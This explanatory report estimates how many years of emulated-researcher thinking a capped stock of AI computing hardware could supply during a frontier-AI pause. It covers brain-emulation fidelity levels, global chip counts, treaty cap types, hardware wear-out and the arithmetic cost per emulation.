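# How many emulated researchers a capped stock of computing hardware could run

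## The question, the terms and the basic calculation

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer program, closely enough that the program thinks, remembers and decides as that person would. People also call it uploading, and the copy an upload. Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal. It still comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because anyone who has a program can copy it and run it faster on faster hardware. A hundred copies of one good researcher could work at the same time, or one copy could do several years of work in one calendar year.

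Some proposals for a long pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) rely on emulations of trusted researchers. Governments would stop or cap the development of frontier AI. While the cap held, the emulations would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, or on the policy that should follow the pause. But emulations would need a great deal of computing hardware, and a cap on AI limits the same hardware. The question is how many years of researchers' thinking the remaining machines could supply.

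### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes down to a chosen level of biological detail, called the fidelity level. The fidelity level largely determines how much computing an emulation needs.

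Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the details of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters a lot for a research project, because the point of emulating someone is to have their judgement on problems they have never written about.

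A neuron is a nerve cell that combines the signals it receives from other cells. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires when those signals push it past a threshold. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike affects another neuron, strongly or weakly. Plasticity is the change in synapses by which a brain learns and forms memories. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses.

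The nearest thing to a working emulation is a program that the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented in March 2026. It reproduces the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, and drives a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies, in *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), describes the body walking, turning and grooming its antennae without any recorded movements to copy. But the program has no rules for plasticity, so its synapses never change and the fly cannot form a memory. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along several dimensions, from pure simulation to full emulation. The fly ranks near the top for wiring, because its wiring comes from a real brain, but at the very bottom for plasticity. Its neurons are single points that add up inputs and fire, while the top grade requires neurons with separate compartments.

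A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as that fly and over three million times as many synapses. Even for flies, mapping is further along than modelling. Google Research announced a complete map of the male fly's brain in *A connectomics milestone*, but a map can't be run as a simulation until someone works out how its cells behave. Mammals lack even a complete brain map. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than in one fly's brain. The largest human piece was about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. Several groups have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons,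 and there was no map of a whole human brain to base them on.

News reports blur these terms. 凤凰网's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) announces in its headline that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has begun cloning brains. It reports on a real experiment in which Gabriel Ocana-Santero of Oxford put a live mouse in a box with four screens and let Claude choose what the animal saw and heard. Claude also received the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals and video. Over three nights it built a "digital mouse" that predicts how the real one will react, running 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The digital mouse is a simulation, because brain waves sum the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, and many different wirings would give the same trace. The "digital twin" of the human brain that a Stanford group plans also looks like a simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims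 to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a model to be fitted to data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and raises doubts about its feasibility.

A human emulation would need a map detailed enough to show single synapses, and the current method of making one destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices and trace every cell through the images. Modellers then have to work out how each cell behaves, partly from recordings of living brains. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls doing this at human scale within our lifetime "a monumental task", and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. One scan would be enough for any number of copies, but each copy would need its own hardware for as long as it ran. The calculation below assumes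 a successful scan and covers only the hardware.

### Where the proposal comes from

Anna Salamon presented an early version in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Carl Shulman. The talk starts from the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will change the world very fast and will probably not share human values. Emulations looked better to Salamon because they are a "relatively known quantity" that would start out with the values of the people they copy. They would not remove the need to deal with AGI, since emulated researchers could design it themselves, and sooner than living ones. Salamon hoped they would design it more carefully.

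Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI and one is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader gets emulations first and can run them a thousand times faster than real time, its four-year lead gives them four thousand years to design safety measures. Salamon made this argument conditional on there being "a lot of hardware". At a speed-up of five, the same lead gives them twenty years.

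Under a pause, the law provides the time that a country would otherwise need a lead to get. But the law also restricts the hardware that Salamon assumed would be readily available.

Salamon was least sure that emulation could come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, and progress in any of the three also helps people building brain-like AI. A decade of quick AI progress made that worry more pressing but also revived interest in emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting near Oxford, attributes the revival to changed expectations about AGI. People had long assumed that emulation was far off and that AGI might be too. Once many of them came to expect AGI soon, some began to ask whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward.

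David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan for such an effort at that meeting. It relied on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and on fluorescent labels to show where different receptor proteins are. Dalrymple thought that with unlimited funding it might produce human uploads before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue between Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host who writes as jacobjacob, discusses the plan at greater length. The host saw uploading as an appealing third option, besides slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because one could "simply" run the researchers faster.

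The dialogue's cost estimate covers only the scan. Dalrymple assumed a nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded elevenfold in each direction to about 1.9 cubic metres. Scanning that in ten years at the speed of a current microscope would take about 600,000 microscopes, or $120 billion at $200,000 each. If the shape of a synapse turned out to reveal its receptors, X-ray imaging could do the job with about $3 billion of equipment. Nobody in the dialogue estimated what it would cost to run an upload afterwards. A commenter pointed this out and guessed that a single upload would need some 1.2 million of Nvidia's A100 chips, at around $30 billion. That figure multiplies half a dozen factors, most of them also guesses, so it is very uncertain.

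Dalrymple also wrote in the comments that uploads from any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and that he was no longer pursuing the idea. One commenter imagined a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned at the door of the exam room and run without plasticity, and guessed that the copy would still do well. The reply was that it might, but that the medallist had become good through months of practice, and a copy that can't learn in that way will not write groundbreaking papers. That seems right for alignment research, where nobody yet knows which skills are needed. An emulated researcher should therefore include plasticity, which increases the computation it requires.

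A 2026 memo on LessWrong, the online forum that also hosted the dialogue, gives a fuller treatment of the missing figure, the computation needed to run an emulation. Starting from one model of neurons and synapses, it estimates the arithmetic that the model needs, the chips to do it, the number of emulations that the world's AI hardware could hold, and how fast they could run. The author is sceptical about the whole proposal and regards a global moratorium as the most favourable case for it. The memo is the obvious estimate to start from, but its numbers need to be derived again from their inputs before anyone relies on them. The author developed the ideas and heavily edited the main text, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices, and the chip count (tens of thousands of H100-equivalents per emulation) comes from one of these appendices.

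### What the machine has to do

A computer emulates a brain in time steps, short slices of simulated time, and calculates the new state of the cells at the end of each one. A common step length is a tenth of a millisecond, which makes ten thousand steps for every second the emulation experiences.

Each step consists of basic arithmetic, and a machine's speed at it is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. This report counts hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI hardware that matches the arithmetic throughput of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This unit makes it easy to add up different chips, but it ignores their memory, which may matter more for emulating brains. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than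 processing power.

Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold at once, and memory bandwidth is how much of that data it can read or write each second. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and moves about 3 terabytes a second, so in a time step of a tenth of a millisecond it can read 0.3 gigabytes, less than half of one per cent of what it holds. A chip whose memory is full of synapse data therefore cannot read every synapse in every time step and still keep pace with a living brain. Either the synapses must spread over several hundred times as many chips, or the program must skip most synapses in most time steps. This choice greatly affects how many researchers the hardware could run.

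### The formula

The quantity to estimate is the number of emulation-years. An emulation-year is one year of time as experienced by one emulation, however long it takes on the calendar. An emulation running at five times the speed of a biological human completes one in about ten weeks. The year includes whatever sleep the emulated person still needs, so it is comparable to a year of a researcher's life, not 8,760 hours of work.

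The number of emulation-years in each calendar year is

emulation-years per calendar year = (capped stock × share × uptime) ÷ hardware for one emulation at real time

where

- the capped stock is all the AI-grade hardware that exists and may lawfully run under the cap, in H100-equivalents;
- the share is the fraction of that stock that goes to emulations;
- uptime is the fraction of the year during which this hardware is actually running them, after repairs and other interruptions;
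- the hardware for one emulation at real time is what it takes to run one brain, at the chosen fidelity level, as fast as a living one.

The last input must already account for the time chips spend waiting for data, so the uptime figure should exclude it. The size of the stock depends on which cap is assumed and how many chips exist when the cap takes effect.

Speed does not appear in the formula because it cancels out, assuming that an emulation running at *v* times real time needs *v* times the hardware of one running at real time. The same hardware then holds only 1/*v* as many emulations, but each lives *v* years per calendar year. For example, hardware that can run ten emulations at real time could instead run two at five times that speed, and either way it would produce ten emulation-years per calendar year.

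In an example with invented numbers, a cap leaves a million H100-equivalents, governments give a tenth of them to emulations, the machines run 90% of the time, and one emulation at real time takes 10,000. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10,000, or nine emulation-years per calendar year, and 27 over a three-year pause. The project could run ten copies at real time, each living through about eleven months per calendar year, or two copies at five times real time, each living through four and a half years per calendar year. The totals are the same, but the two faster copies would probably do better on a problem in which every step depends on the one before, and the ten slower copies on a problem that splits into many separate parts.

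Speed cancels out only if the hardware an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, and it may not. If an emulation needs 10,000 chips for their memory, and their arithmetic units are mostly idle, it might run five times faster on the same chips. The project would then get 45 emulation-years a year instead of nine. If traffic between chips becomes so heavy that five times the speed takes ten times the hardware, the allotment holds one fast copy and yields 4.5 emulation-years a year. Running an emulation slowly can make up for a shortage of arithmetic capacity but not of memory, because the whole brain must be loaded at any speed, unless the project moves part of it to much slower storage.

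Errors in the inputs compound because the formula only multiplies and divides. If the stock, the share and the hardware per emulation could each be wrong by a factor of three, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction if all the errors push it the same way, and by about seven if they are independent. The share is a political choice that a government could set by decree. The hardware per emulation has the widest range, because nobody knows how much biological detail a working mind requires.

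## How much hardware a cap would leave

The first input to the formula is the capped stock, and its size depends on what the cap restricts. People use "compute cap" for rules that have little in common, some of which would leave every existing chip running.

### What each kind of cap does to the total

A ceiling on a single training run limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose a law set the ceiling at a fifth of that, or 10^26. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, each running at 40% of its theoretical 10^15 operations a second, would reach the ceiling in 29 days. The developer would then have to stop training that model, but would still own all 100,000 chips and could use them to serve existing models to customers.

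The wording of such a ceiling could still matter a lot. Running an emulation is not training a model, but it uses operations for as long as it continues, so a law that limited "any computation" and not just training would eventually make every emulation illegal.

A limit on operations per second applies to each machine, however long it runs. With a limit of 10^20, the largest legal cluster would hold about 100,000 H100s, at the same 10^15 operations a second per chip. Owners could run as many clusters of that size as they had chips for, so the total again stays the same. But no single emulation could use more than one cluster, which might limit its speed, or rule it out if one brain needs more than 100,000 chips.

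Other rules would ban large clusters unless inspectors can monitor them, which would reduce the lawful stock by the number of chips that owners fail to register. Smuggling despite US export controls gives some idea of how many that might be. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. A sanctioned emulation project couldn't use hidden chips, but they would be a problem for the pause.

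A halt to chip production stops the stock from growing, and the stock then shrinks as chips wear out. A halt would probably be easier to enforce than the others because production depends on so few companies. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of their high-speed memory, and one Dutch company makes the most complex machines that TSMC depends on. Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain and made up about 6% of the chips sold in 2025.

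A destruction rule would immediately shrink the stock by a set fraction. Under a consolidation rule, chips would move to a few supervised sites. Some would be too old to be worth moving, but most would survive, at sites where a government could easily reserve some of them for emulations. The two rules could therefore have nearly opposite effects on an emulation project, though the same treaty might well contain both.

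The fullest published draft of a pause treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with extensive verification because the parties would not trust each other. But it would preserve access to safe current AI applications. A good deal of hardware would therefore still be used for chatbots and similar applications, and emulations would have to compete for it.

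The draft also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This could cause problems for emulations, because inspectors would need to confirm that a data center was emulating a brain and not training a model, and nobody has had to tell the two apart before.

No binding international cap of any of these kinds is in force in December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged at publication that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. Existing government rules are much weaker. Export controls affect which country gets a chip. Several governments impose requirements on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation, but developers who meet them can go ahead.

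### How much hardware exists

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install after delivery, or about 12 million if they take six. An often-quoted figure of "more than 15 million" comes from the launch of Epoch AI's chip database, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026.

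These are estimates, since most chip companies don't publish sales figures. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's reported quarterly revenue, divides it among chip models using what executives say on earnings calls, and then divides by an estimated price for each model. Nvidia's chief executive later gave sales figures that can be used to check the results. By October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million, slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, which is fairly accurate for this kind of work.

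The evidence for the other companies is weaker. The estimate for Google's chips, called TPUs, relies on statements by Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of their production costs. Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the least confidence in the estimates for Amazon. Most of the 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure.

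The count leaves out small chipmakers, gaming cards (which some AI practitioners use) and anything sold before 2022. It also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. For now these gaps probably matter little. But a treaty would need its own definition of an AI chip, and a low threshold would cover a lot of hardware that nobody currently counts.

The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025, so the figure for December 2026 is an extrapolation. The total sold tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were new that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate held throughout 2026, manufacturers added about 33 million more, and the total sold is now a little over 50 million. About 11 million of those would be from the last quarter and still awaiting installation, which would leave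 about 42 million running.

Two other figures suggest that this is about right. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, and 2.6 times 16 million is also about 42 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The extrapolation implies about 9 million H100-equivalents from all makers in that quarter, so Google's share would be a bit over a fifth, close to its share of about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

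The calculations below assume that about 40 million chips are running worldwide. If a cap let owners install everything they had already bought, the figure would be about 50 million. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips one emulation needs.

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The first prediction fell between Epoch AI's figures for chips running and chips sold, and the second matches the extrapolation. Dean converts chips into H100-equivalents slightly differently from Epoch AI, but the results are similar for most chips.

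### Who has it

The stock is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It is even more concentrated by location. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. An agreement between those two countries would cover about four-fifths of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites, found largely from satellite images and building permits, that together hold an estimated 44% of that capacity.

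OpenAI, one of the main targets of a pause, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's running capacity. Much of the rest goes to smaller AI developers, cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. So even a pause that closed every frontier lab would free less than half of the stock, unless it also took chips from businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The labs' share may well have grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding hardware faster than the industry as a whole.

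### Why the date of a freeze matters

The stock grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month. From a base of 40 million H100-equivalents, that adds roughly 3 million a month, nearly twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. A production halt agreed at the end of 2025 would have left 16 million running. One agreed at the end of 2026 would leave about 40 million, and, if growth continues, one agreed at the end of 2027 would leave 100 million.

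The date a cap starts is a bigger source of uncertainty than the count of existing hardware. Epoch AI's intervals usually allow for an error of a factor of 1.5 in its estimates. The stock of hardware grows by that factor in about five months, and treaties often take longer than that to negotiate.

Anyone who plans to use the pause to run emulations has a reason to delay the cap, because each year of delay gives them two and a half times as much hardware. But AI developers get the same hardware in the meantime and will use it to build the systems that the pause is supposed to prevent.

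The growth rate may not hold. Epoch AI estimates that the whole stock has grown an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that average includes 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Using 3.3 for 2026 would give 53 million running, which is probably too high. There is some evidence of a further slowdown in 2026, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

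Buyers who expected a halt might also try to stockpile hardware beforehand. It is doubtful how much they could get, because memory manufacturers already could not keep up with demand at the end of 2025.

### How a frozen stock wears out

While the stock is growing this fast, worn-out chips barely affect the total. Epoch AI records 2022 sales of about 283,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those chips had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen by only 1.4%, so Epoch AI can ignore retirements without much error. Once production stops, nothing replaces the lost chips, and most of the hardware could be gone by the end of a decade-long pause.

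How fast that would happen depends on how long chips last. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, though it notes elsewhere that the exact figure is controversial. In another of its analyses, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. But that figure measures when developers move on to better chips, and many of the old ones keep working elsewhere for years.

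The same doubt applies to the range of three to six years. Owners retire working chips partly because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A production halt would mean no newer chips, so owners would presumably keep the old ones running as long as they could. But if the halt also covered memory and networking parts, technicians would have to repair broken machines with parts from other machines.

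The table shows three ways that a stock frozen at the end of 2026 might decline. The first two assume that every chip fails at the same age. They use the sales history above, in which about 62% of capacity is in chips less than a year old at the freeze and 87% is in chips less than two years old. The third assumes that 10% of the remaining chips fail each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

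| Years after the freeze | Left if chips last 3 years | Left if chips last 6 years | Left if 10% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | nearly all | 90% |
| 2 | 62% | nearly all | 81% |
| 3 | none | 97% | 73% |
| 4 | none | 87% | 66% |
| 5 | none | 62% | 59% |
| 6 | none | none | 53% |

Real chips don't all fail at the same age, so the sudden drops to zero are artificial. But because most of the stock is so new, a frozen stock could hold up well for a few years and then lose a great deal in a short time. This would be bad for a plan in which the brain scans become available late in the pause. If every chip lasted six years, emulations ready in the second year would have nearly all the hardware, and those ready in the seventh would have none.

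Steady losses have a milder effect, but it still matters. At 10% a year, ten years of pause provide about as much computing as 6.2 years at full strength. At 20% a year, they provide only about four years' worth. A treaty could avoid this problem by letting factories replace broken chips one for one, under inspection. But that would preserve a chip industry's skills and machines during the pause, which some supporters of a pause would dislike.

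### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the electricity a site needs. Epoch AI's chip sales database, launched in January 2026, covered 15 million H100-equivalents, and *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Doubling that to include the rest of each site's equipment gives about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

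The figure is a little higher at a real site, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Dean forecast only 0.7 kilowatts for 2026. That looks optimistic for a stock that still includes so many older chips, although the average should be falling because newer chips need less electricity for the same arithmetic (leading chips improve by about 40% a year).

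On these figures, the world's 40 million H100-equivalents need between 28 and 64 gigawatts. New York State's peak demand is similar. Electricity would not limit emulations that take over existing data centres, because the power plants and grid connections already exist. It could limit a government that wanted to move millions of chips to a new supervised site, because the site would need its own supply.

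### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, according to its specifications, by the H100's maximum. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on very short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for most AI models. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

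Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can have very different amounts of memory. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, and Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent. A site with 100,000 H200s can hold 14.1 million gigabytes of data, compared with 8 million for a site with 100,000 H100s. If memory limits how many emulations a site can run, the H200 site could run about 75% more.

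Sales data don't show exactly how much memory the world has, because Nvidia doesn't say how many of its Hopper chips were H100s and how many were H200s. The 4 million Hopper chips it had sold by October 2025 could have between 320 million and 564 million gigabytes in total. The Blackwell generation is similarly split between the B200 and the B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

Li compared the growth in raw arithmetic with the growth in the capacity to run AI agents, using an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. In one year, arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6 and the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6. The index is designed for language models and wouldn't carry over directly to brain emulations. But emulations also depend on memory and the connections between chips, so the hardware available for them may be growing faster than a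 count of H100-equivalents suggests.

A chip's speed also depends on the precision an emulation needs. As a rough rule, doubling the number of bits in each number halves the speed. An emulation that needs 16-bit arithmetic would run at about half the chip's 8-bit rating, and one that needs 32-bit arithmetic at perhaps a quarter.

### Four stocks to calculate with

The later estimates of emulation-years use four amounts of hardware. Each is the capped stock multiplied by the share that goes to emulations, since only the product matters. For example, emulations would have the same amount of hardware with 1% of an intact world stock as with 10% of what remains after nine-tenths of the world's chips are destroyed.

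The power column uses 0.7 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The memory column shows how much memory the stock would have if it were all H100s or all H200s.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Power | Memory, in millions of gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reserved site | 100,000 | 70–160 megawatts | 8–14 |
| 1% of the world stock | 400,000 | 280–640 megawatts | 32–56 |
| 10% of the world stock | 4 million | 2.8–6.4 gigawatts | 320–564 |
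| The whole world stock | 40 million | 28–64 gigawatts | 3,200–5,640 |

The reserved site is modest by current standards. Epoch AI records that xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and New Carlisle is seven times that size. New Carlisle's cost is about $35 billion. At the same rate, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion, which one government could pay without a treaty.

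One per cent of the world stock is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A coalition could get that much by taking over a single large data centre, and few people outside the AI industry would notice.

Ten per cent is a little more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined at the end of 2025. To reserve this much, governments would probably have to requisition most of the hardware some frontier labs were using, or take capacity that cloud companies had already sold. Reserving it seems possible under a treaty that shuts down frontier training, but only if running emulations is one of the treaty's main purposes.

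The whole stock of 40 million H100-equivalents is an upper limit on the hardware emulations could use. If it were too small to run a useful number of researchers, no smaller share would be enough. Nobody proposes giving emulations all of it, which would mean switching off every chatbot, recommender system and AI coding tool in the world, including the applications that Scher and colleagues want to preserve.

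## How much arithmetic each level of brain detail needs

The hardware that one emulation occupies depends first on how much arithmetic it does each second, which is uncertain by at least several powers of ten. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that most later work starts from, gives estimates between 10^15 and 10^43 FLOP/s for one human brain running in real time. The range is wide because it covers several levels of brain detail. The roadmap estimates the arithmetic for each level separately and leaves open which level a working mind needs.

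### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

The roadmap has eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Each level adds smaller parts of the brain to those in the levels before it. The roadmap gives no estimate of the arithmetic needed for the first two levels, which represent only mental modules or whole brain regions, or for the last, which represents quantum effects.

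| Level | What the program represents | What it still leaves out | FLOP/s at real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | Single neurons and their spikes | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Every neuron's spikes and the state of every synapse | Voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of each neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10^22 |
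| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | Proteins and gene activity | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | How proteins join into complexes | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of those complexes | Where they sit in the cell | 10^27 |
| 9. Their distribution | The position of complexes inside the cell | The motion of single molecules | 10^30 |
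| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule | Quantum effects | 10^43 |

The number of operations per second needed at each level of detail is the product of three numbers: how many things the program tracks, how many operations it spends on each per time step, and how many time steps it takes per second. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 synapses, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second. That makes 10^19 operations per second, although their table lists 10^18.

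The electrophysiology estimate assumes 10^11 neurons, each divided into 10,000 pieces, for a total of 10^15 pieces. At 1,000 operations per piece per step and 10,000 steps a second, that comes to 10^22 operations per second. But the table lists the 1,000 operations as the requirement for a simulated millisecond, which contains ten steps. If they cover all ten, the total should be 10^21. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 for nearly the same model, apparently because it uses 1,200 operations per millisecond as if they were 1,200 per second. Correcting this also gives about 10^21.

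The metabolome level has ten times as many pieces as the previous level and tracks 100 substances in each, so there are 10^18 concentrations to update. With the same 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 steps, this takes 10^25 operations.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap aimed to forecast when computers would be powerful enough for emulation, and they point out that a tenfold error in the arithmetic each emulation needs moves that date by only about five years. With a fixed stock of chips, the same error changes the number of emulations by a factor of ten.

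On these estimates, the four levels from metabolome to distribution probably need too much computation to be feasible, and the single-molecule level certainly does. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents have a combined theoretical peak of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, at 10^15 per chip, which is 1/250 of what one emulation at the metabolome level needs. So the proposal depends on an emulation working at level 4 or 5, or on somebody finding a way to simulate the chemistry with much less computation.

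### The two models in the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues count operations for two specific models, and both belong near levels 4 and 5.

The simpler model uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron is a single point, like those in the fly program. It has one voltage, which incoming spikes push up and which leaks away between them. This takes only 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Each synapse has a fixed strength and turns a spike into a current that rises and then fades. The model leaves out nearly everything else, and Zanichelli and colleagues offer it as a lower bound.

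The more detailed model uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. These describe the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the cell's membrane, so they reproduce the shape of a spike as well as its timing. The model also divides each neuron into five segments, called compartments, calculates a voltage for each, and lets current flow between neighbours. It can therefore represent differences in voltage between dendrites, the long branches that hold most of a neuron's synapses.

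Compartments matter because a branch can do some processing of its own. Two spikes that arrive close together on the same branch may set off a local electrical response that two spikes on different branches would not. A point neuron just adds up its inputs, so it responds the same way in both cases. Zanichelli and colleagues think that five compartments can probably capture this kind of computation, but that a highly detailed model might need hundreds.

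In the detailed model, a synapse's effect depends on its recent activity. Each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down when spikes arrive in quick succession and recovers within seconds.

The data behind the report put the cost of each neuron at 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s and that of each synapse at 8 × 10^4, which is 8 operations at each of 10,000 steps a second. For a whole human brain:

- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
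- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

This agrees with the rounded figure of 10^19 on the project website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The synapses take 98% of the arithmetic. One neuron needs more than forty times as much arithmetic as one synapse, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, and this kind of program updates all of them at every step, even when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program would skip most of those updates and need much less arithmetic.

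The total is close to the 10^19 that the 2008 factors give for just a spiking network, partly by coincidence. The 2025 count uses a sixth as many synapses but ten times as many steps per second, and these differences nearly cancel.

The 2025 estimate is also about a thousand times lower than the 2008 estimate for electrophysiology, although both use Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The main reason is the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume roughly one per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron, while the 2025 model has five per neuron. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, each needing as much arithmetic as in the 2025 model, the total would be about 6 × 10^20, more than forty times the 2025 estimate.

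A moderate increase would add much less arithmetic. Each neuron would need about 230 compartments before the neurons required as much arithmetic as the synapses. With 100, the total rises by only 40%. An event-driven program would be more sensitive to this increase, because it saves mainly on synapses and so the neurons make up a larger share of its total. Without event-driven updating, simpler neurons would save little, because synapses account for most of the arithmetic. A model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003 produces most known firing patterns with about a hundredth of the Hodgkin–Huxley arithmetic, but using it would reduce the total by at most 2%.

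The length of the time step matters more, since halving it doubles the work. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation needs steps shorter than about a millisecond to capture the timing of spikes, and steps of about a tenth of a millisecond to follow ion channels as they open. Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that long steps can also make simulated neurons fire in unison when the real ones would not.

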